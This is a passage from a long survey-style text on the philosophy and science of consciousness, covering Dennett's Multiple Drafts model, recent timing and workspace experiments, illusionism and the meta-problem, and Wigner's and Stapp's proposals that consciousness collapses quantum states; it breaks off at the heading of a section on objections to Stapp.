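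Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that a reaction test would not decide between the Orwellian and Stalinesque accounts. Suppose people have to press a button as soon as they see red. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect them to respond about equally fast whether or not a green spot follows, so they must start to press before the brain has registered green. A defender of the Orwellian account takes this as proof that they were already conscious of the red spot, but a defender of the Stalinesque account answers that they reacted to it before they were conscious of it, as people sometimes do.

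Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that the dispute is empty:

1. Both accounts can agree about which contents the brain fixes, and where and when it does so.
2. They also agree about everything the person will do, say and remember, and about how it will all seem to that person.
3. They differ only over whether the revision comes before or after the content becomes conscious.
4. So no evidence, from inside or outside, could tell them apart.
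5. So, at these short intervals, there is no fact for them to disagree about.

The claim in step 1 matters because two explanations can seem the same to the person and still be different. *The Magic of Consciousness*, a guide to a filmed lecture by Dennett, gives two explanations of déjà vu. A signal might reach a "familiarity detector" in the brain twice, a few milliseconds apart, or the detector might go off by mistake. Unlike the two accounts of colour phi, these explanations describe different events in the brain, so a neuroscientist might be able to tell which had happened even though the person having the experience could not.

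Dennett and Kinsbourne also do not deny the difference over longer periods. If someone goes to a party on Sunday and on Monday acquires a false memory of seeing a woman in a hat there, that person had no such experience on Sunday.

Scientists have disagreed in this way about real data. The physiologist Benjamin Libet argued that a touch becomes conscious only after up to 500 milliseconds of activity in the cortex. The philosopher Patricia Churchland asked nine people to say "go" as soon as they felt a touch. They took 358 milliseconds on average, which she thought showed that Libet's figure was too long. Libet replied that they could have started to speak before they were conscious of the touch. According to Dennett and Kinsbourne, both were wrong to assume that the touch became conscious at an exact moment.

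### Replies and newer experiments

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the 1992 article with replies from other researchers, including Block's (1992) *Begging the question against phenomenal consciousness*. The charge of begging the question is strongest against step 5. Nobody will ever know whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he crossed the Rubicon, but the number was either even or odd. The time at which an experience began could be a similar fact, even if no trace of it remains.

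Dennett can answer that we know what it takes for Caesar to have an even number of hairs, whereas in colour phi both sides have described everything the brain does, and it is unclear what further fact there could be about when consciousness starts. But this answer assumes that consciousness is nothing more than what the brain does. Chalmers denies that, so he can accept all the experimental results and still reject step 5. The argument therefore gives him no independent reason to give up the hard problem.

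Another possibility is that consciousness begins when brain activity passes a threshold. Scientists could time this without assuming a theatre. Dennett and Kinsbourne reply that the order in which contents pass the threshold makes no difference to the order a person experiences unless other brain processes can detect it. This is a good reason not to infer the experienced order directly from the order of events in the brain. But it does not show that an experience has no starting time, since people could be wrong about when their experiences began.

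Step 4 is also stronger than it needs to be. Suppose scientists found that one kind of brain event accompanied consciousness in every uncontroversial case. They could then check whether that event happened before or after the green spot in colour phi. The result would be evidence, though not conclusive evidence.

Some recent experiments come close to such a test. In *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019) showed people a vertical line followed by pairs of lines further and further out, which looks like two streams moving apart. If the lower half of the first line is slightly to the left of the upper half, the later lines seem to have the same offset, although they are straight. If a later line has the opposite offset, the two cancel out. People could not report the first offset on its own even when they tried. The offsets combined in this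 way for at least 290 milliseconds in everyone and up to 450 in some.

In another experiment, the offsets came at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. The first two merged, but people could report the last one separately, although it came only 160 milliseconds after the second, so closeness in time alone does not determine whether offsets merge. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues infer that the brain processes features unconsciously during a fixed window and that people perceive the result when the window ends. This account is Stalinesque, but the results are equally compatible with the Orwellian alternative that people see each offset for an instant and then forget it.

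The windows are more of a problem for the claim that there is no natural place to draw a line. If merging stops when a window ends, that point is not arbitrary. The windows do vary in length, and *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration of unconscious visual feature integration* (2023) found longer ones when people had more to process. They are also hard to interrupt. In *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024) found that flashing another object, such as a ring, during the stream did not stop the merging. Dennett could accept all this and say that the end of a window is only the point at which certain features stop merging. Calling it the start of consciousness requires a further argument.

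In *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026) recorded electrical activity from the scalp during the same task. About 200 milliseconds after an offset appeared, a computer could detect it from activity that was strongest at the back of the head. A different pattern, further forward, followed roughly 400 to 600 milliseconds after the start of the stream. With two opposite offsets, people did no better than chance (47 per cent), but the computer could distinguish these trials from trials with no offset and could identify when the second offset had appeared.

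Menétrey and colleagues interpret the change of pattern as the shift from unconscious to conscious processing. Their results show that the brain holds details that people cannot report, as we would expect from the Multiple Drafts model. But the later pattern also accompanies the person's answer, so it may reflect reporting more than experience. The recordings also do not show whether the earlier stage was unconscious, or was conscious and then forgotten.

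### Fame in the brain

Dennett came to think that "multiple drafts" was not a vivid enough metaphor, and told Frankish that consciousness is more like fame than television. Someone can appear on television at an exact time without anybody noticing, whereas fame takes time and consists in having effects on many people. Contents in the brain compete for influence, and the winners affect what the person remembers, thinks about next and does. They do not gain any extra glow. Suppose someone is reading on a train. The noise of the wheels has almost no effect on them, but when they hear the name of their station they close the book, stand up and later remember the announcement. For Dennett, that kind of difference in influence makes one content conscious and the other not.

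A content needs more than a little influence to become famous. When a disc flashes on a screen and a ring quickly appears around the place where it was, people report only the ring. Yet they do better than chance when they have to guess whether there were two shapes, so the disc affected their guesses without becoming famous. Dennett doesn't say exactly how much influence a content needs, and on his view we should not expect an exact amount, just as we don't expect an exact number of admirers to make a singer famous. His account also implies that a vivid experience with no further effects is impossible, although many people think they can imagine one.

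If influence is what matters, a theory of consciousness cannot stop at the point where something "enters consciousness". In 1991 Dennett said that we must also ask "And then what happens?", and in 2018 he called this the hard question. He thinks researchers neglect it partly because of how they design experiments. A volunteer who has agreed to press one button for a tone and another for a click can do very little with what they hear. Outside the laboratory, the tone could lead to almost anything, such as a memory of a song, a joke or an unpaid bill. Dennett suggests that small positive and negative emotions attached to contents determine which contents gain influence, but this is only a sketch of a mechanism.

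### Workspace theory and the 2025 test

Fame in the brain resembles Baars's global workspace, since in both theories contents compete to become widely available. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others have developed a version in which a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, suddenly amplifies a content and broadcasts it, a process they call ignition. Ignition gives consciousness a fairly definite time and place, which Dennett's model does not. This difference was already visible in the title of Baars and Fehling's (1992) reply to Dennett and Kinsbourne, *Consciousness is associated with central as well as distributed processes*.

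Few experiments have compared theories of consciousness directly. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a survey in which only 7 per cent of experiments tested more than one theory and 15 per cent challenged one. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, compared workspace theory with integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness is a network's power to affect itself as a unified whole and is located mainly towards the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance what would count as passing or failing, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. Chalmers was a co-author.

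Of the study's 256 participants, 120 had brain scans (fMRI), 102 had recordings of their brains' magnetic fields (MEG), and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. All of them looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, shown from different angles for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each, while watching for a few target images.

| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
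|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold the content? | Prediction: the prefrontal cortex should carry it. It carried the category of an image, but not its identity and little or nothing about its orientation. | Prediction: the back of the cortex should carry it best. It did, and adding prefrontal data did not help. |
| What happens while the image stays on? | Prediction: prefrontal activity should surge when the image appears and again when it goes. In the main analysis, none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern. | Prediction: activity at the back should last as long as the image. It did at 25 of 657 electrodes, but information about orientation faded. |
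| Which areas work together? | Prediction: the prefrontal cortex should briefly synchronise with visual areas. The planned measure did not show this, but an exploratory one did. | Prediction: areas at the back should stay synchronised. They did not. |

Using signals from electrodes at the back of the brain, a computer could tell faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy. With prefrontal electrodes, accuracy was about 70 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Poor equipment is unlikely to explain the missing surge when an image disappeared, because many of the same prefrontal electrodes responded strongly when it appeared. The failure to find lasting synchrony is less conclusive, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered most. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and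 colleagues, 2026) describes later plans to test the two theories in non-human primates and mice.

These results have only limited bearing on Dennett's model. It does not require a surge in the prefrontal cortex, so the absence of one does not count against it. The finding that detailed information stays mainly at the back of the brain fits his claim that contents need not travel to a central place, but it also fits several other theories. Even the shortest images lasted half a second, so the study did not test his claim about much shorter intervals. The results did not contradict Dennett's model partly because it makes fewer exact predictions than the two theories under test, which does not count in its favour.

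Even a workspace theory that passed every test would leave Chalmers's question open. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, think it unfair to hold this against such theories, because they set out to explain only access, meaning when information becomes widely available. Dennett cannot use this defence, because he claims that to explain access and its effects is to explain experience.

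### Whether any step needs quantum physics

Dennett and Kinsbourne cite Penrose's 1989 suggestion that a materialist explanation of timing puzzles like these would require a revolution in fundamental physics. On their account, the content "green" never appears in the brain before signals from the green spot could have produced it. The puzzle arises only from assuming that events in the brain must occur in the order in which people experience them. They also reject a comparison, made by a commentator on Libet's work, between the difficulty of timing one's own intentions and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because it assumes that there is an exact moment which the act of observing disturbs, and they deny that there is one.

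None of the four steps of the model requires a special quantum effect. Nerve cells can fix contents by responding differently to different signals, and they can revise them by passing signals to one another. Lasting changes in the connections between cells can store memories, and a question can affect which contents lead to speech. These processes involve quantum physics only in the trivial sense. The model may still be incomplete.

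## Dennett's denial of qualia and the illusionist position

Critics of the Multiple Drafts model think it leaves out the most important part of consciousness. In their view, it may explain how the content "red" affects memory and speech, but not how red looks. Dennett answers that he has left nothing out, because there are no qualia of the kind his critics have in mind.

### What Dennett denies

Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, took his title from a joke dictionary of philosophers' names, in which "to quine" means to deny resolutely the existence of something real or important. He does not deny that people have conscious experiences, or that these have properties. When coffee tastes bitter to someone, some property of an event in that person makes it so. What he rejects is a special kind of property, which philosophers have traditionally described as

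- ineffable: nobody can put into words exactly how coffee tastes to them
- intrinsic: the taste belongs to the experience itself, whatever its causes and effects, and has no parts to analyse
- private: no outside test could show how coffee tastes to someone else
- directly apprehended: people know the taste just by having it, without any need for evidence.

Dennett offers a test of whether someone believes in qualia in the sense he is attacking. He describes a machine that analyses a sample of wine and prints a description as good as any expert's. Anyone who feels sure that the machine lacks something human tasters have, however well it performs, believes in qualia in this sense.

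### Chase and Sanborn

His main example concerns two tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who help keep the taste of Maxwell House coffee the same from year to year. Both loved the coffee when they joined the company, and neither likes it now. Chase says that it tastes the same as ever, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker. Sanborn says that his standards have not changed but the coffee tastes different to him, so something must have gone wrong with his taste buds or with a later stage of perception.

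Either man could be mistaken. Suppose each man's enjoyment has fallen from 9 to 3 on a ten-point scale. Chase attributes the whole drop to his standards, and Sanborn attributes it to the taste. But a loss of two points from a changed taste and four from changed standards would produce the same drop, and each man can detect only the total by introspection. To separate the two causes, he must compare today's taste with one he remembers from years ago, and memory can drift, which is why adults who visit their old school are often surprised at how small the desks are.

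Outside tests can help in extreme cases. If Chase cannot recognise a coffee he tried a few minutes earlier, we should doubt his claim to recognise a taste from six years ago. Damage near Sanborn's taste buds would support his story. But any test of what the men say or do measures their judgements, which depend on both taste and standards, so it cannot separate a small change in taste from a small change in standards.

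Dennett then asks whether a complete account of the brain would settle the matter. He imagines that surgeons rearrange the nerves from Chase's tongue so that sugar tastes salty. Chase gradually adapts, until he calls sugar sweet again and behaves exactly as he did before the operation. Scientists discover that he adapted through a change in how his brain compares new tastes with remembered ones. Perhaps the taste arises before the comparison, and sugar still tastes salty to Chase, but he doesn't notice because his memories have changed to match. Or perhaps the taste arises after the comparison, and the adaptation has restored the old taste. The scientists know everything that happened in his brain, but not whether to place the taste before or after the comparison. Asking Chase would not settle it, because his opinion is what they set out to check.

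This leaves defenders of qualia with an awkward choice. If the taste is separate from Chase's reactions to it, he cannot tell by introspection whether it has changed, and his opinion is no more reliable than a guess about whether he has a fever. If his reactions are part of the taste, he can be sure that it has changed, but then the taste is not intrinsic. Chase's wife takes the latter view when she tells him disliking the coffee changes the experience. Some beer drinkers likewise say they never learned to like the taste of their first sip, because beer now tastes different to them.

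A defender of qualia can reply that Chase knows directly how the coffee tastes now, and that only the comparison with the past is uncertain. Someone can see how tall a tree is without remembering how tall it used to be. Dennett objects that this knowledge is empty if nothing follows from it about whether Chase or Sanborn is right. That objection seems hasty, since the knowledge could be only about the present. The coffee example shows that people know less about their qualia than they suppose. To conclude that there are no qualia, Dennett has to move from "nobody could tell" to "there is no fact", as he did with colour phi, and critics who rejected that step there will reject it here too.

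Dennett also explains why tastes and sounds *seem* ineffable and simple. Spies once tore a Jell-O box in two so that two agents could recognise each other by fitting the halves together. In practice, the torn edge is too complicated to describe except as the shape that fits the other half. Similarly, a coffee drinker's brain responds to a complicated property that the drinker can identify only as "the taste I recognise". With practice, people can notice parts of an experience that once seemed simple. The lowest string of a guitar seems to make a single, indescribable sound, but someone who has just heard the octave harmonic, which a player gets by touching the string lightly at its midpoint, can hear the same overtone within the original note. This explains well why experiences seem simple, but it does less to answer the hard problem, because someone who now hears two parts in the note can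 still ask why either part sounds like anything.

Brain injuries raise a further difficulty for the traditional idea of qualia. One patient could sort colours without error but could not name the colours he saw, and was unaware that anything was wrong. Another complained that colours looked "drained out". In most people the abilities to sort, name and comment on colours go together, so nobody has to decide which of them shows how colours look to a person. Dennett reports that when an injury affects some of these abilities but not others, philosophers who are confident about qualia disagree sharply over what to say.

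### Heterophenomenology

If people can be wrong about their own experiences, scientists need a way to use what people say without assuming that it is true. Dennett calls his method heterophenomenology, the study of experience in someone other than oneself. He explains it in *Who's on First?*, a 2003 article reprinted in *The Magic of Consciousness*. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Record what the person says and does, along with what happens in their brain and surroundings.
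2. Interpret the words and button presses as statements, and use them to list what the person believes about their experience.
3. Treat the list as a description of how things seem to that person, without deciding whether it is true, much as one follows the plot of a novel.
4. Explain why the person has these beliefs. Some of them may turn out to be true.

In 1971, for example, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether both showed the same object from different angles. People said they rotated one of the objects in their imagination. Shepard and Metzler tested this by measuring how long people took to answer. The time rose steadily with the angle, by about one second for every 60 degrees. This supports the idea that people do something like rotating an image, but Zenon Pylyshyn and others explained the same times differently, and the dispute was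 still going on when Dennett wrote.

Levine objects that a theory of consciousness must account for experiences themselves, not just for people's beliefs about them. Dennett replies by asking how the two could differ. Experiences that people did not believe they had would be as inaccessible to them as to the scientist. If people believed in experiences that they did not have, only the belief would need explaining. And if someone insists that part of an experience cannot be put into words, the scientist can add that belief to the beliefs to be explained.

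Heterophenomenology is hard to fault as advice about method. Chalmers would rather trust reports unless there is a specific reason to doubt them, but he accepts that both approaches allow the same experiments. However, Dennett's reply does not cover the most ordinary case, in which someone is in pain and correctly believes it. Levine can say that the pain and the belief both need explaining. Heterophenomenology is neutral on this point, so it cannot show that a scientist who has explained all the beliefs has nothing left to explain.

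The article also softens Dennett's earlier view about timing. A word flashed just before a patterned rectangle can influence people's later answers, although they say they never saw it. In 1992 Dennett and Kinsbourne held that in such cases there was no fact about whether people had been conscious of something and then forgotten it. By 2003 Dennett allowed that a well-confirmed theory might give scientists a good reason to prefer one answer or to declare the question ill-posed. Recordings like those Menétrey and colleagues published in 2026 could help build such a theory.

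### Illusionism and the user illusion

In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) gave Dennett's position the name that most philosophers now use. He introduces the position with the example of people who seem to move objects by thought alone. We could accept that they have this power and revise physics, explain the power by known forces such as electromagnetism, or look for a trick. Similarly, dualists and those who appeal to new physics want to revise science to account for consciousness, most physicalists try to explain felt qualities by known brain processes, and illusionists look for a trick.

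Frankish defines illusionism as the view that experiences only seem to have phenomenal properties. On this view, introspection responds to real physical properties of brain states but misrepresents them as simple felt qualities. Illusionists therefore replace the hard problem with the "illusion problem" of explaining how this misrepresentation arises and why it is so convincing.

Many physicalists hold the milder view that felt qualities are real and physical, and that we are mistaken only in thinking them ineffable, intrinsic and private. Frankish calls this weak illusionism and doubts that it is stable, because without those features it is hard to say what remains of the felt quality, apart from a physical property that makes people believe in one. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, agrees that physicalists have no middle position. He accepts illusionism but rejects physicalism,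 partly because he thinks combining the two leaves our judgements about consciousness without any rational basis.

Critics often accuse Dennett of explaining consciousness away. John Searle, in a passage reproduced in *John Searle and Daniel Dennett on Consciousness*, compared Dennett's 1991 book to a performance of *Hamlet* without the prince. Scientific American's *An Epitaph for Daniel Dennett, Philosopher of Consciousness* is also critical, but acknowledges that he never flatly said consciousness does not exist.

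Illusionists agree that people see, hear and suffer, but disagree with their critics about what these states are. *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (Frankish, 2024) compares them to Hippocrates, who denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction but not that people had seizures. Galen Strawson objects that "consciousness" just means the felt quality, so Dennett has kept the word while denying what it refers to. Both sides are partly right. In the everyday sense, in which patients lose consciousness under an anaesthetic and later regain it, illusionists believe in consciousness as firmly as anyone. But they do deny phenomenal consciousness, if that means having felt qualities over and above anything the brain does.

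Dennett compares the illusion to a computer screen. Someone who drags a document icon into a folder icon can control the machine without understanding it, although there are no folders inside. Dennett calls this a user illusion, and he thinks that people's view of their own minds is another. But the brain has many unconscious systems with limited access to one another, and no inner user looking at a screen. The illusion appears in what the whole person judges and says.

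Frankish suggests how this might work. Suppose someone touches a hot pan.

1. The burn changes what the person attends to, expects, wants and feels inclined to do.
2. Other brain systems monitor this pattern of reactions and build a simplified model of it.
3. The model feeds into thought and speech, but leaves out nearly all the detail.
4. The person therefore judges that the burn has a single, simple, awful quality.

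Such a model would let people plan to avoid burns and warn others about them without knowing any neuroscience. Frankish presents this account as a suspicion, and it will need experimental support.

### The meta-problem

Philosophers other than illusionists also want to know why consciousness seems so hard to explain. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, defines the meta-problem as the problem of explaining why we think there is a hard problem. Saying things such as "I can't see how consciousness could be physical" is behaviour, and Chalmers accepts that brain processes can probably explain all human behaviour. The meta-problem is therefore one of his "easy" problems.

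For illusionists, a solution to the meta-problem would show how the illusion arises. Chalmers believes consciousness is real, but he expects it to be closely connected to the mechanisms that make people talk about it, so understanding these mechanisms would rule out some theories. Papineau, who defends a more orthodox physicalism, also thinks that explaining people's intuitions about consciousness is the key to a satisfactory account. Andy Clark, Karl Friston and Sam Wilkinson propose one solution, which Closer to Truth's *Meta-Problem of Consciousness* outlines. They describe the brain as a system that constantly infers what is causing its sensory signals, and suggest that it comes to treat some of its intermediate conclusions as especially certain.

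A solution also has to fit what people think. When Chalmers wrote, he knew of no experiments on whether ordinary people find zombies conceivable or think that Mary learns something. Berent's experiments and the mixed opinions in the 2025 survey of lay views have since provided some related evidence, which bears on a difference between Dennett and Frankish. In *Magic, Illusions, and Zombies*, a 2018 exchange with Strawson in The New York Review of Books, Dennett called belief in qualia a philosopher's illusion that takes hold of many people when they reflect. Frankish thinks that evolution may have built the illusion into everyone. Mixed opinions fit Dennett's description slightly better, though people might have a built-in illusion without drawing any conclusion from it about physics. In *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, Mandik (2016) doubts that people in general are under any such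 illusion.

Solving the meta-problem might also give illusionists their best argument. If a film and a weather balloon fully explain why someone believes in alien spacecraft, the belief is no evidence that there are any. Chalmers sets out a similar argument about consciousness:

1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If so, those beliefs are not justified.
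3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Chalmers replies that much depends on what "independent" means. Physicists could in principle explain why someone believes there is a table in the room by describing only particles and light. The belief is still justified, because the particles make up the table. In the same way, consciousness might be what carries out the brain processes that lead us to believe in it. Chalmers admits that it would still seem a matter of luck that consciousness, and not something else, carries them out. The argument is strongest against people who accept causal closure but hold that consciousness is non-physical and has no effects, and much weaker against physicalists who identify felt qualities with the brain processes that cause the beliefs.

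### Would an illusion of experience be an experience?

The best-known objection to illusionism is that it contradicts itself. A stick in water can look bent without being bent, but it still *looks* some way to someone, and that is an experience. In his exchange with Dennett, Strawson argued that any illusion of having conscious experience would itself be a conscious experience. Searle said that, for consciousness, the appearance is the reality. Nagel made a similar objection in his 2017 review of Dennett's *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*.

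Illusionists reply that "seems" has two meanings. When we say that a stick in water seems bent, we may mean that it gives us a certain felt experience, or that something in us represents it as bent and inclines us to judge that it is. Illusionists use the second meaning when they say that people seem to have felt qualities, because they mean only that introspection represents people as having them. They would contradict themselves if they meant that people have a felt experience of having felt experiences. Most people suppose, for example, that they see a whole page of print sharply, although they can read only a few words at a time without moving their eyes. They misjudge how much they see, and this mistake need not involve an extra, sharp picture of the page.

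Chalmers accepts this reply. He thinks that illusionism is coherent but false, and argues as follows:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If illusionism is true, nobody feels pain.
3. So illusionism is false.

Frankish would reject premise 2, because he says that pain is real and that we misunderstand its nature. Chalmers thinks illusionists should reject premise 1 instead, because they face the hard problem again if they admit that people feel pain in the sense that seems obvious from introspection. Illusionists can add that their view predicts people will find it obvious that they feel such pain. Chalmers agrees about the prediction, but says his evidence is the pain itself, not the fact that he finds it obvious.

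In 2004 Dennett told Frankish that he too has the intuition that zombies are possible, but dismisses it just as he dismisses the feeling that the sun goes round the earth. The comparison helps him because it shows that a false belief can go on feeling true. But astronomers could explain why the sun appears to move without denying that it appears to. Illusionists have to explain the appearance itself as a judgement or representation that involves no feeling, and this is the weakest part of their reply. Someone can wrongly judge that today is Tuesday without anything vivid going on, so illusionists need to explain why the judgement "I am in pain" is so different.

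Part of the answer may be that introspective representations are richer than judgements about dates and affect emotion and behaviour far more strongly. Illusionists must then explain how a brain state could represent a felt quality if no one has ever had one. Frankish suggests that people may combine a general idea, "a simple inner quality", with the ability to recognise particular brain states from the inside. They then think "*that* quality", much as someone at a séance might point and say "that ectoplasm". This shows how people could think about something that does not exist, but it does not explain why such thoughts should make it seem that anything hurts. Frankish acknowledges that explaining these representations is a major challenge for illusionists. In *Not Disillusioned*, a reply to his critics, Frankish (2016) recommends that researchers distrust, for now, the intuition that felt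 qualities are real and see how far an illusionist research programme can get. This is a reasonable research policy, but it is not yet a reason to believe that illusionism is true.

### Suffering

Strawson also objects that if Dennett is right, there is no suffering, and no one has ever really caused anyone pain. Illusionists answer that they are explaining what suffering is, which presupposes that it exists. But even if illusionists believe in pain, they might have to conclude that it matters less than we thought.

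François Kammerer, himself an illusionist, presses this point with an imaginary man called Piotr. Every night Piotr wakes and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable. He cannot move or speak, and by morning he has forgotten everything, with no lasting effects. Piotr also has an imaginary zombie twin who goes through the same hour. Many people think that the zombie's hour would be less bad, or not bad at all. Kammerer argues that if felt qualities would make suffering bad, the zombie's state could be exactly as bad only by an amazing coincidence. Illusionists, who think that everyone's pain is like the zombie's, may therefore have to change some of their moral views.

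Frankish replies that people do not compare the two cases fairly. They imagine Piotr's pain by recalling the worst pain they have had, but imagine the zombie's by thinking of a few abstract states such as "a desire for it to stop". If illusionism is true, the pain they recalled was a hugely complex set of reactions, and anyone who could imagine the zombie's state in full would be imagining the same thing. Frankish also considers pain without these reactions. Piotr would have no racing heart, no fear and no wish for relief, and would not even believe that he was in pain. It is far from obvious that this state would be terrible. Frankish concludes that pain is bad because it takes over our attention, disrupts our thoughts and leaves us helpless and desperate for relief.

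If this account of pain is correct, illusionists have no reason to care less about pain. But people who believe in felt qualities will say that helplessness and desperation are bad only because of how they feel, so they will not accept Frankish's explanation of why pain matters unless they already accept his account of pain.

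## The proposal that consciousness collapses quantum states

Illusionists avoid a conflict between experience and physics by denying that people have felt qualities. A few physicists and philosophers instead give experience a role in physics by suggesting that consciousness makes a quantum superposition collapse to a single result.

### Von Neumann's chain

In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann set out quantum mechanics with two laws of change, the Schrödinger equation and collapse on measurement. This raises the question of where in a measurement the collapse happens. Take the electron from earlier, with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8. If the measuring device obeys the Schrödinger equation, it joins the superposition. So does the light from its dial, then the observer's eye, and finally the brain:

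0.6|0>|dial 0>|brain 0> + 0.8|1>|dial 1>|brain 1>.

Every link in this chain is made of atoms, so there is no obvious place for the equation to stop applying. Closer To Truth's *Wigner–von Neumann's Consciousness-Collapse* describes von Neumann's proof that the boundary between observer and observed can be placed anywhere along the chain without changing the predictions. Whether the collapse happens at the dial or in the brain, the observer has a 0.36 chance of seeing 0.

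That is true only if nobody tests the larger links for interference. In *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, Chalmers and McQueen (2021) point out that experiments could in principle distinguish between collapse at different links. For example, a suitable joint measurement on the electron and device would give one particular result with probability 0.98 if both alternatives were still present, but only 0.5 if the device had already collapsed. Nobody can yet make such a measurement on anything as large as a dial.

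Von Neumann did not clearly say that consciousness causes collapse. Fritz London and Edmond Bauer came closer in 1939, when they wrote that the observer's consciousness plays an essential role. Physicists long read this as a restatement of von Neumann's view. French notes in *From a Lost History to a New Future* that London had studied phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, before he became a physicist, so London may not have meant that the mind acts on matter.

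### Wigner's friend

The physicist Eugene Wigner proposed in a 1961 essay that the chain ends at the conscious observer. In his best-known argument, a friend measures the electron inside a closed laboratory while Wigner waits outside.

1. If the friend obeys the Schrödinger equation, the laboratory is in a superposition of "friend saw 0" and "friend saw 1" until Wigner asks about the result.
2. When Wigner asks, the friend answers "0", say, and adds that this was already clear before the question.
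3. So the friend's experience was definite all along, and the superposition in step 1 is wrong.
4. A single atom in the friend's place really would be in a superposition.
5. So conscious beings do not obey the Schrödinger equation.

Wigner thought it absurd that the friend could have been "in a state of suspended animation" before answering. Denying that the friend is conscious could avoid this, but in a passage reproduced in Laussy's *Wigner61a*, Wigner called that an unnatural attitude close to solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists.

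The friend's answer does not establish step 3. In the many-worlds interpretation there are two branches, and in each the friend truthfully reports having already seen a result. Step 5 is also hasty, because a person differs from an atom in size as well as in consciousness. If superpositions of large objects collapse spontaneously, the result was definite as soon as the device registered it. Wigner claimed that no fully consistent quantum mechanics could leave out consciousness, but Allori and Bricmont answer that the de Broglie–Bohm theory is fully consistent and leaves it out.

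Wigner preferred a second argument. We know of nothing that is affected by another thing without affecting it in return, so if the body influences the mind, the mind should influence the body. This gives dualists a reason to look for the mind's influence on the body. Physicalists can accept the principle and say that conscious brain processes already affect the rest of the body.

Wigner gave up the idea in the late 1970s. In a 1982 lecture he said that his earlier view was open to the charge of solipsism. He also credited H. Dieter Zeh's 1970 work on decoherence with convincing him that he had been wrong to treat large objects as isolated systems, as he had in the story of the friend. Primas and Esfeld (1997), in *A Critical Review of Wigner's Work on the Conceptual Foundations*, make a similar criticism, on the grounds that every material system interacts with gravitational and electromagnetic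 fields. This criticism undermines Wigner's description of the laboratory, but decoherence does not select a single result, so the measurement problem remains.

Allori and Bricmont retell an example from Penrose that shows how strange the view is. Suppose the weather on a lifeless planet is in a superposition. A space probe photographs the planet and sends the picture to Earth. If only consciousness causes collapse, the weather doesn't become definite until someone looks at the picture. Chalmers and McQueen reply that many cosmological theories already allow large objects to be in superpositions in the early universe, when there were no observers. Their reply shows that the view is coherent, though still hard to believe.

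Few physicists believe that consciousness collapses quantum states. At a conference on quantum mechanics in 2011, only 2 of 33 participants said that the observer plays a special physical role, such as causing collapse. But *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes a recent revival of interest, mainly in versions more precise than Wigner's.

### Stapp's account of mental effort

The American physicist Henry Stapp, who has developed his theory since the 1990s, gives the mind more to do. In this theory:

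1. The mind puts a yes-or-no question to the brain, such as "Is the brain in the state that goes with holding the arm up?"
2. The brain collapses to the "Yes" state or the "No" state, with chances given by the Born rule.
3. Between questions, the brain obeys the Schrödinger equation.

*On the foundations of quantum theory* (2018) explains that, in Stapp's view, the physical state of the universe does not determine which questions the mind asks. But in *Von Neumann's Formulation of Quantum Theory and the Role of Mind*, Stapp accepts that unconscious brain activity does almost everything and should largely determine the questions.

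In Stapp's proposal, the mind cannot choose the answers, but it can keep the answer at "Yes" by repeating the question quickly. Physicists call this the quantum Zeno effect, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes seemed to show that nothing can move. Stapp compares it to the saying that a watched pot never boils.

Suppose that a state left alone would change completely from Yes to No in one second. Along the way it is in a superposition, and after 1/n of a second the amplitude of Yes is cos(π/2n). The chance of the answer "Yes" at that moment is the square of this amplitude. A "Yes" returns the state to its starting point, so the chance of getting "Yes" at every one of n evenly spaced measurements is

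[cos²(π/2n)]^n.

| Number of measurements | Chance of "Yes" at each | Chance of "Yes" at all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.976 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.9998 | 0.98 |

The effect arises because, over short times, the chance of leaving the Yes state grows with the square of the time. With ten times as many measurements, each interval is a tenth as long, and the chance of leaving during each is about a hundredth as large. The total chance of leaving therefore falls to about a tenth.

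Stapp applied this to effort in *Quantum Physics in Neuroscience and Psychology*, written with Jeffrey Schwartz and Mario Beauregard. On his account, someone who tries hard to keep an arm raised holds the matching brain state in place for longer than someone who doesn't try. Most actions require brain activity to change, so Stapp also needed to explain how effort affects changing patterns of activity. He did this in *A model of the quantum-classical and mind-brain connections* (2008), which models the brain as something that swings back and forth like a pendulum. The mind repeatedly asks whether the activity is where it should be at that moment, and the answers keep it close to the expected path.

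Stapp's theory violates causal closure even though every answer obeys the Born rule. In the example above, a mind that asks a hundred questions raises the chance of staying in the Yes state from 0 to 0.98, and nothing physical determines whether it asks them. Such a mind would leave a statistical trace, so the theory is testable in principle, but in practice researchers would have to know how the brain would have behaved without the questions.

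### Objections to Stapp

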